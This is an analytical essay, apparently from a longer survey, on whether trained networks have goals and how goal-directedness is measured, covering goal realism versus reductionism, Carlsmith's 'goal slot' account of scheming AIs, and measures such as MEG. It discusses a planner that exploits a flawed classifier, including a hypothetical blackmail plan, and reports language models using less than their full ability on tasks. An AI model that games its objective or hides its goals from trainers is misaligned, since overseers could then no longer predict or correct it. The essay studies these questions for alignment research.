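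Stich came to distrust the last step, from the falsity of folk psychology to the non-existence of beliefs. If the word "belief" refers only to things that fit nearly everything folk psychology says, then a few errors in folk psychology would mean that there are no beliefs. By that standard, most of the things science now accepts probably don't exist either. The philosopher William Lycan suggests that the word refers to whatever inner state turns out to be roughly the right one. In that case almost no discovery could show that beliefs don't exist, but the same would be true of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, since we could say that it was really oxygen. Stich had expected the truth to lie between these two views, but he came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true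 nor false.

### What carries over to goals

Because an AI system of this kind is itself a network, the argument no longer needs to assume that networks are good models of the human mind, and in that respect it is stronger for trained networks than for people. It is weaker in other respects. Network A stored sixteen sentences in the same 73 numbers, but a grid network that pursues one kind of target has no other goals to superpose on it. The objection about kangaroos also loses much of its force, because a goal can be a temporary state that lasts only as long as the pursuit.

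The example of Alice and her two desires carries over best. A network that navigates a grid might go to the cheese wherever it is, and to the upper right corner when there is no cheese. If the cheese is in that corner and the network goes there, was it pursuing the cheese or the corner? There may be no answer if the network consists of thousands of rules of thumb and the ones it used respond to both.

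An eliminativist might conclude that the network has neither goal. That seems too strong, because we can still use one ascription to predict what the network will do in other mazes if we move the cheese, and the other to predict what it will do if we remove it. We only lose the ability to explain this run through the maze by one goal rather than the other. That loss would be serious in a system with many aims. If a language model helped a user, for example, we would want to know whether it did so out of concern for the user or to please a grader.

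### The Churchlands and Rosenberg

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology is a false theory and that neuroscience will eventually replace it. Ramsey and colleagues say that work openly draws eliminativist conclusions from the prospects of models like theirs. Belrose and Pope list Paul and Patricia Churchland, Dennett and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg as sympathetic to some form of goal reductionism. But they add in a footnote that Rosenberg and the Churchlands deny that mental states can really be about anything, which implies there are no goals.

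That view differs from Dennett's. David Mathers pointed out in a comment on the essay that if desires are dispositions to behave in certain ways, then people do sometimes want a beer. If no mental state is about anything, then nobody has ever thought about going to the shops for milk. Mathers also saw no reason for the denial to stop at mental states. If it covers language too, we can't even say that science sometimes represents the world fairly well.

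Eliminativism of this second kind doesn't depend on how a network stores information. Finding a goal variable would refute someone who denies goals only because networks contain no separate states, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that no physical state can stand for anything. That person would also deny that the route planner's destination line stands for the charging station. They would still need to describe what happens when an engineer edits the line and the robot goes somewhere else. They could say that changing the line changes where the robot ends up, and that description would serve almost every purpose for which an engineer talks about goals.

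### The goal slot

Belrose and Pope were disputing something more specific than folk psychology, the claim that training is likely to produce AIs that hide their real goals from their trainers. They thought that many people who believed this claim were relying on goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily prior to behaviour. They illustrated goal realism by quoting Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which describes a system with a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever goal is in the slot. The engine includes the system's model of the world and its ability to plan. If someone changes the goal in the slot, the engine immediately works towards the new one, as the route planner does when an engineer edits its destination.

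Carlsmith was describing how other people talk, and he considers it a very open question whether trained networks will have this "clean" kind of goal-directedness. He contrasts it with a "messy" kind, which emerges from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires. In a messy system, it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. Some of these systems break down easily, like the Sphex wasp, which repeats a routine after it has stopped being useful. Carlsmith thinks the two kinds lie on a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do a task that someone has just described to us, but we also sometimes take a cookie because we walked past the jar.

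If goals and abilities are mixed together, changing the goal will also change how well the system performs, which would not happen if the goal sat in a separate slot. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people working on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, however hard Bob tries, because Bob's compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals.

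Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot because slots are inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system ready to pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. Suppose an eight-by-eight grid contains ten different objects. A network that only goes to the cheese needs the cheese's position, which takes 6 bits because there are 64 squares. A network with a slot that could name any of the ten objects needs all ten positions, or about 60 bits. It also can't use shortcuts that work only for cheese. Carlsmith makes a related point about a bond trader, whose rules of thumb may work better than reasoning explicitly about every trade but would fail in the cryptocurrency market.

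This argument works well for a network that pursues the same target throughout training, but it is much weaker when the task keeps changing. A company that trains an assistant to do whatever its users ask in effect gives it a new goal each time, so the extra information becomes useful. Carlsmith expects AIs that match humans on diverse tasks to have a reasoning engine they can apply to new purposes. Such an engine would make it more likely that the system has a slot for the current request, but it wouldn't show that the system also has a lasting goal of its own.

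Belrose and Pope's other evidence is that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. John Wentworth, the essay's most detailed critic on goals, replied that a system trained as a whole can still end up with modules. Evolution, for example, never assembled animals from separately tested parts, yet animals have distinct organs. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) had given reasons to expect flexible problem-solving in trained systems. One of the essay's two writers answered his point about modules by saying that the concept of modularity was too vague to be useful. Wentworth agreed that nobody had a good formal definition yet, but said that every science starts out with informal concepts.

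Wentworth's point shows that evidence about training methods doesn't settle what training produces, but it doesn't show that networks have goal slots. Wentworth doubted, with low confidence, that the architectures of early 2024 favoured a general-purpose search procedure inside the network. Wentworth also thought the section's overall conclusion was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

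### Whether goals supervene on behaviour

Wentworth also objected that a reductionist could reduce goals to something in the mechanism rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a footnote, where they argue that goals supervene on behaviour. A system's goal, they say, can't change without a change in what the system would do in some possible scenario, because otherwise the new goal would have no practical consequences. They also say that when one thing supervenes on another, the second is generally at a lower level. They add that goals may not supervene on brain states alone, since a change in someone's circumstances might change their goals without changing their brain. They admit that the argument isn't airtight.

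The comparison between behaviour and brain states isn't quite fair. Suppose we move the grid network from its maze to a warehouse, where the same patch of colour marks a charging station instead of cheese. If its goal is now the charging station, its weights alone don't determine its goal. Neither does its policy, because the network still maps the same images to the same moves. Its behaviour has changed only if we describe it by what it achieves in its surroundings. If we count the surroundings as part of behaviour, we should also allow them alongside the weights, and then goals supervene on weights plus environment just as well as they do on behaviour.

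This follows from the footnote's premise. The weights, the network's connections to the world and the environment together determine what the network would do in every scenario, or at least how probable each action would be. So if two systems with different goals must differ in what they would do, they must also differ in at least one of those three things.

The phrase "some possible scenario" also brings in much of the mechanism. No record of behaviour could cover every maze that fits in an eight-by-eight grid. The weights determine whether the network would go left in a maze nobody has drawn. Behaviour across all possible scenarios is therefore a set of dispositions that the mechanism fixes, and it includes much more than the behaviour anyone has seen.

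We could also count scenarios in which someone edits the system. The route planner and the list of answers copied from it make the same moves in every grid. But if we edit one line of the planner, it goes to a new destination from every starting point, whereas editing one entry in the list changes only one move. If edits count as scenarios, the two systems behave differently, and the claim that goals supervene on behaviour is compatible with goals being pieces of mechanism. If edits don't count, the claim implies that the planner and the list have the same goal, so anyone who thinks that a list has no goals will reject the claim.

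Finally, supervenience is a poor guide to which of two things explains the other. The route planner takes the routes it does because its destination line names a particular destination. But if the rest of the program stays the same, that line can't change without changing the route the planner would take in some possible grid. The line therefore supervenes on the routes in the footnote's sense, and by the footnote's reasoning the routes should be more fundamental, even though the line explains them. The footnote gives us good reason to think that every difference in goals shows up somewhere in behaviour, but not that behaviour is more fundamental than goals.

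### A hospital planner with an explicit objective

Belrose and Pope have a better argument against inferring a system's goal from one of its components. They imagine a program that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The program searches through plans and scores them on an explicit objective, so it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. We might expect its goal to be avoiding lawsuits.

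What it actually does depends just as much on the language model. If the N proposals are independent, the chance that the program picks a particular plan x, leaving ties aside, is

N × p(x) × w(x)ᴺ⁻¹

where p(x) is the probability that any one proposal is x, and w(x) is the probability that any one proposal gets a worse score than x. A plan that the language model never proposes has no chance, however good its score would have been. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier's effect to updating on evidence, with the language model's habits as the starting point.

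They expect that, with a very large N, the program would find plans that exploit mistakes in the classifier, such as one that tells the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. To see how much N matters, suppose that one proposal in a thousand is a cleaning plan, that cleaning plans always get the best scores, and that all the other proposals include surgery. The program then picks a plan with surgery only if none of the N proposals is a cleaning plan, which has probability 0.999ᴺ.

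| Number of plans proposed | Chance that the chosen plan includes surgery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

The classifier is the same in every row. With ten proposals, the program is a fairly ordinary, cautious surgical planner, and with ten thousand, its plans are about keeping rooms clean. Saying that it is trying to avoid lawsuits wouldn't lead us to the right predictions in either case. Someone who badly wanted to avoid lawsuits might blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. If the language model proposes that once in a trillion times, the chance of it appearing among ten thousand proposals is about one in a hundred million. Belrose and Pope add that it probably wouldn't get the best score anyway, because the classifier learned from past plans and would score talk of checking procedures as safer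 than talk of blackmail.

So finding a component that scores plans for lawsuit risk isn't enough to justify ascribing the goal of avoiding lawsuits to the whole system. The score still helps determine what the program pursues, because the program would choose different plans if we replaced the classifier with one that estimated cost. A goal realist can say that we misread the component, and that the program's real goal is a low score from this classifier. That fits the cleaning plans well, but it leaves out the language model, which we need to explain why the program schedules surgery when N is ten.

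Wentworth broadly accepted that an internal "goal" needn't correspond neatly to anything in the world, but he expected training to push such goals towards a rough match with natural features of the environment. This seems more likely for a component that develops because it helps the whole system succeed than for a classifier that engineers trained separately on old records and then added. Belrose and Pope concede that real systems are very unlikely to follow their simple design, but they expect those systems to share the basic process of using scores to select among internal computations.

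### Behaviour in the training data

Belrose and Pope also argue that goal reductionism makes goals easier to predict. In their view, virtually all AI systems learn to imitate some distribution of training data. If the data show behaviour we would describe as pursuing a goal, a system that models the data well will behave in a way we can describe similarly.

The corner-going network shows the limits of this method, since its successful training runs were consistent with pursuing either the cheese or the corner. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can illustrate conflicting patterns, and that which pattern will have more influence in unfamiliar situations is a major open question.

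Wentworth thought they were in effect arguing for behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without appealing to inner states. Wentworth also thought the good reasons for abandoning it in psychology probably apply to language models too. One such reason is that a list of what someone does can't define their desire unless it also mentions their beliefs, and defining a belief in this way likewise requires mentioning desires.

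The essay's side replied that psychologists had abandoned behaviourism for pretty bad reasons, and that the case for it is much stronger in AI. Training algorithms such as REINFORCE directly raise the probability of some actions and lower the probability of others. This is true of the actions the network takes during training, but the algorithm works by changing weights that also affect what the network does in mazes it has never seen. The rewarded actions alone don't determine what it does there.

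Belrose later commented that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, which separates their view from eliminativism. In the same discussion, Carlsmith objected that their view may not capture the role of explicitly represented goals in human action. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the flight will achieve it. A goal reductionist can accept that he has this representation, but if it explains why he bought the ticket, then in this case the goal came before the behaviour.

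## Measuring how well a goal describes behaviour

Realists and reductionists both expect a system's goal to show in its behaviour, so both can use a measure of how well a given goal describes that behaviour. Computer scientists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. A policy maximises a utility function if no other policy would get a higher total utility on average. Every policy maximises some utility function, so doing so isn't enough to show that a network has a goal.

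### Why "it maximises something" is empty

Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. If we award it 1 point whenever it does what it in fact does, and nothing otherwise, its twitching is optimal. The same method works for a grid network that goes up five times and then bumps into a wall until time runs out. An even simpler method is to give every outcome the same number, so that every policy maximises the total. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this method back to work on inferring rewards from behaviour around 2000.

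Neither function helps us predict behaviour. The first gives a point to each move the policy makes, so we need to know what the network will do before we can write it down. The second fits all policies equally well, so it doesn't favour any prediction over another.

Requiring the policy to be the only one that maximises the function would rule out the second trick but not the first. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report a general result of this kind. They compare two descriptions of a process that takes in observations and puts out actions. A mechanistic description explains the actions by internal states. A belief-and-goal description specifies a hypothetical environment that the system takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success, and explains the actions as the best way to make that event happen at least once. Both describe the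 same process and are not competing hypotheses about it.

Every process has a description of the second kind. A process can be the only optimal behaviour under such a description if and only if it is deterministic. The proof uses a trivial description, in which the system believes that it can't succeed if it departs in any way from its actual behaviour. A process that acts at random can't be the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic processes that would do equally well.

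Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as new information comes in doesn't help either. McGregor and colleagues show that if a belief-and-goal description fits a process now, an updated version of it will fit after the next observation. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose its first move leads either to success and room X, with probability 0.9, or to failure and room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in room X, and action B would bring a first success in room Y. The system should choose B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. It therefore behaves as if it were certain of being in room Y.

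One result on deterministic processes was presented as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. A useful measure therefore needs to restrict the goals it considers or penalise complicated ones, as Dennett's test for real patterns does. It also needs a baseline to compare the goal against, such as another kind of description or random guessing.

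### An agent or a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as an agent that pursues goals with describing it as a device that has simple reactions. In the test, the experimenter steers a triangle through a grid with walls and four balloons of different colours, and a program infers from the moves which description fits the triangle better.

A device here is a table that lists a move for each of 24 situations. A situation consists only of the device's last move and what is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the four colours). An agent heads for one of the four balloons by the best route. Both have some probability of making a different move from the one their table or goal calls for.

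The program first calculates how probable the observed moves would be for each device, and averages over all the devices to get D. It then does the same for agents, averaging over the four goals and all rates of error, to get A. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 12 in a million and D about 13 in a billion, so the probability of an agent was 99.9%. Some tables would have produced the same path, but most would have sent the triangle elsewhere, which lowers the average.

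The table below gives minus the natural logarithm of A and D for several paths, so a lower number means a better description.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
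| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The path that changed direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to switch partway. With a single fixed goal, the agent score would have been 92.1 and the path would have been classified as a device's. The list of possible goals included only balloons, so "it wants to avoid walls" was never considered. The result therefore depends on which agents and devices are included in the comparison.

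Another limitation is that the program only compares the two descriptions, so it can give one a high probability even when both describe the behaviour badly. In the last row, it gives a probability of 92% that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would score 138.6, better than either description.

Besides the grid, Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone, a thermostat and the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Physics describes the stone better than a goal does, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. For the thermostat, the goal description and the mechanical one are about equally simple. The Go network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the mechanical one, which would be a huge list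 of weights. A purely reactive network can therefore be an agent on this approach, which makes the approach suitable for the grid network made up of rules of thumb.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the idealised version of the method, a device can be any computer program, and a program of n bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Because some of these programs contain a planner, the shortest device description is never much longer than the agent description plus a planner. This limits the agent description's advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run. This would restore much of the advantage for an observer with limited computing power, but not for observers with unlimited computing power, such as Nozick's Martians.

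### Bits of evidence for a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with blind guessing rather than with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour when we assume that it pursues a given utility function U with some degree of competence.

To calculate it, we take every average level of utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, we find the most random policy that achieves it, because any further regularity would be an assumption that the goal doesn't justify. We then pick whichever of these model policies best predicts the real one, and subtract the score we would get by guessing:

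MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log₂ π*(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

π is the real policy and π* ranges over the model policies. The sum is over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes, s is what it observes and n is the number of options. E is the average over what the real policy does. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one holds the cheese, and moves left or right. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse reaches it in 90% of trials, whichever side it is on. The most random policy with that success rate moves towards the cheese with probability 0.9. Its average score as a prediction of the mouse's moves is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Guessing at random scores −1, so the difference is about 0.53 bits.

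| Trials in which the mouse gets the cheese | MEG in bits | With a sign added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore gets the same score as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote on the grounds that the measure concerns how likely the result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when the policy does worse than chance, as in the last column, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. A high unsigned score doesn't justify saying that the mouse's goal is to get the cheese.

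MEG measures how well a particular goal, here getting the cheese, predicts behaviour. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and scores 0, even though we could predict its moves perfectly. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. A path of 20 moves with four options each could score up to 40 bits, so a higher score on a longer task may just mean that there was more evidence.

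When nobody knows which utility function to test, a program can search a class of them and report the best score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where the reward is 10 points on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. Its score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach by luck. The best score from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares described it well.

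In another, less reassuring experiment, the researchers made the best policy for the true reward choose at random 10% of the time. It scored only 2.4 for that reward, but 26.1 for the utility function that the search found. This may be partly because MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system can get a low score for the goal that produced its behaviour because its errors don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

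The choice of variables matters even more. If the utility function U can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including that of a creature that only twitches. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it wouldn't be very informative to measure how directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

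The score also covers only the conditions in which we observe the system. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, Langosco and colleagues' network would have scored the same for reaching the cheese as for reaching the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. But they object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether someone labels certain variables "mechanisms".

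### Separating effort from ability

A network that never reaches the cheese may be pursuing it badly or not at all. Arghal and colleagues give this ambiguity as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. MEG allows for incompetence by including model policies at every level of success. However, a system that tries hard but performs badly still gets a low score.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a system uses:

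GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its ability.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimates a model's ability by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate one block's height. The researchers recorded its errors in this test, added errors of the same size to the true heights in the tower task, and simulated a builder who picks the two blocks that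 appear tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17.4 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. The model's score is its gain over random pairs divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2 / 2.4, or 0.5.

A second task tests willingness to think. The model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third task, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The fourth task combines all of this with noisy measurements.

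Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. None used its full ability on the first and fourth tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

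The scores reflected performance relative to ability. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well there as in the separate building test. GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers when told that its answer didn't matter. It built better ones when told to "really go for it", but this closed only part of the gap.

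The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the parts of a task, which the researchers checked by reading its reasoning, and that a short test takes less motivation than a long task. It measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that takes one measurement and stops may be pursuing brevity effectively, so a low score is evidence against its pursuing the goal in the prompt, but not against its having other goals.

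### Classifying networks by how they were trained

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a policy has a goal without proposing what that goal is. They compare three ways of producing a policy. The first chooses every action at random, and the second finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on a random reward function. The third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places and so should favour policies that look far ahead. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under one method to its probability under a less demanding one.

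Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two methods. If the classifier gives a probability p that a new policy came from the more demanding method, the ratio is p / (1 − p). At p = 0.8, the policy is four times as likely under that method as under the other.

In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies that did well on some reward tended to keep moving and to visit states with many exits. In a harder test, the researchers trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi, then changed 70 to 80 actions in working policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifiers' scores, but the scores stayed roughly the same.

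They also fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and others only from errors on one random token per text. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from their activations, even in models trained on a different set of problems, and it ranked models trained on ten tokens per text between them.

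This shows that the amount of feedback has a detectable effect on a network, but not that the effect is goal-directedness. A model that learns from one token per text is still learning to predict text, and it is hard to see why less feedback would give it more of a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there are few clear examples to check such a classifier against. Without more of them, we can be confident only that it detects how the network was trained.

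### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests behavioural measures, particularly MEG, against awkward cases. In one case, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it. Wandering about is therefore optimal, and the mouse seems to count as pursuing cheese whatever it does.

MEG avoids this result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. All policies then get the same average utility, and the most random of them is blind guessing, so the utility function predicts behaviour no better than guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because none of them is directed towards the cheese at all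 by this measure.

MEG scores a system in a particular environment, not the system alone. A mouse searching an empty grid for cheese may well want cheese. Its score of 0 means that this grid provides no evidence either way, and we would have to test the mouse in a grid with cheese to find out.

If we replace the mouse with a stone, optimal and random behaviour again coincide, because the stone can't move. A decision with only one option adds log₂ 1, or 0 bits, so the stone scores 0 too. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this case. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives 0 divided by 0 for the stone, which seems reasonable, since the question of how well a goal describes its behaviour doesn't arise.

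In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. The score is 0 if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, but a mouse that always goes left could score 1 bit if utility also depends on the route. These scores don't conflict, because the first is about falling into the hole and the second is about going left.

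The case of two mice is harder. Both can smell the cheese, both watch each other, and they move at the same time. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so a diagram of what influences what contains a loop. When one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

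We can avoid some of this by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first mouse's surroundings. If each mouse responds only to moves the other has already made, the loop disappears, and we can calculate the first mouse's score as before. The score then holds only against that opponent, so we have to measure again if the second mouse learns and changes its strategy. This is a serious practical limitation for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, but the score can have a definite value even when it is hard to calculate.

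### Whether the number is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". On their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of it. They also raise the problem of how finely to describe a goal, which concerns the choice between goals. Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that judging whether something is an agent first requires deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to include, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary.

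*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate goals. This seems right as far as it goes. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, so a suitcase on a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the track. That doesn't make speed a matter of opinion, because people who agree on the frame get the same answer. Likewise, anyone who uses the same mouse, grid and utility function will get 0.53 bits. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective, but others can check them once the starting weights are written down.

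We can also keep the frame fixed and change the system. If two networks face the same mazes and we score both for reaching the target, any difference in their true scores must come from the networks. We can therefore learn something about a system from its score, even if the score is a relation between a model and that system. The score doesn't show that the network contains a stored goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right to warn against reading more into it.

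The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, but no such rule converts a network's score for reaching a square into its score for touching a colour. Abel and colleagues say that nobody has yet given a precise mathematical definition of the frames used for such scores.

Measures of goal-directedness can also disagree about the same behaviour. A mouse that always avoids the cheese, although it could always reach it, gets the maximum MEG score but −1 on Everitt and colleagues' formula. A mouse that reaches the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits on MEG. On Everitt and colleagues' formula, it scores 1 if 90% is the best it can do, and 0.8 if it could have succeeded every time. Both are called measures of goal-directedness, but MEG measures evidence that behaviour is not accidental, while the formula measures how fully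 the mouse uses its ability.

Scientists usually come to trust a new quantity when different tests of it agree, and there is a little evidence of such agreement here. Everitt and colleagues found that their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when they counted how many measurements each model took or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This evidence is limited because it comes from only eight models and one world of blocks.

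Measures of how well a goal describes behaviour are about as objective as other statistics of how well a model fits data, and less objective than temperature or speed. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents, without first assuming that the agents have inner goals. This could reveal behaviour that a toy grid would not, but someone still has to decide which patterns in the simulation count as persistence. In either setting, researchers should choose the variables and candidate goals before they see the behaviour, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can find a goal that fits.

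## Which goal a system has when several fit

A system can score very high on a measure of goal-directedness even when the observer is wrong about its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested sample paths through a small grid using a method from Orseau and colleagues, which estimates the probability that an agent rather than a device produced a path. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led reliably to the square where the target used to be, and about 7% for the path of a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The evidence that the first policy had some goal was overwhelming, but an observer who said its goal was the target would have been wrong.

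Often the evidence fits several incompatible ascriptions equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Sometimes one well-chosen test removes it, and sometimes no test could.

### Flies, black dots and cheese

Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's pond, nearly every small black dot that moves is a fly. A frog after flies and a frog after black dots would snap at the same things and eat the same number of flies, so natural selection would have favoured both equally. Fodor concluded that we can't determine from the frog's evolutionary history which of the two it is after. The goal "flies or lead pellets" fits the history just as well if no frog ever met a pellet, and we can add alternatives indefinitely. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

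If the frog snaps at a pellet rolled past it, its goal could be to catch black dots, or it could want flies and have mistaken the pellet for one. To tell which, we would need to know what happens next, for example whether the frog learns to leave pellets alone after eating a few.

Goals can also differ only in how specifically we describe them. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to claim it for later. In their general version of the problem, one goal is a list of conditions and another adds one more condition to that list. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can test any single condition, such as by swapping the cheese for a fresh piece, but there is always another condition we could add.

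We don't always need to decide which of several fitting goals a system has. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants this piece of cheese" give the same predictions until somebody swaps the cheese, so if nobody is going to, we can leave the question open. Our predictions can fail, though, when we have left out a condition that held throughout our observations and then stops holding.

### Many rewards for one policy

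Computer scientists meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy and tries to work out the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let R list the reward for arriving at each square of a grid, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value. P_π and P_a are tables giving the probability of moving from each square to each other square, under the policy π and under the action a. The policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

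(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality holds for every square. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward, allowing for delay, that the agent can expect from each square if it sticks to its policy. The condition therefore means that no single change of move would take the agent somewhere better.

A constant reward always meets this condition, so no observation of an agent's moves can rule it out.

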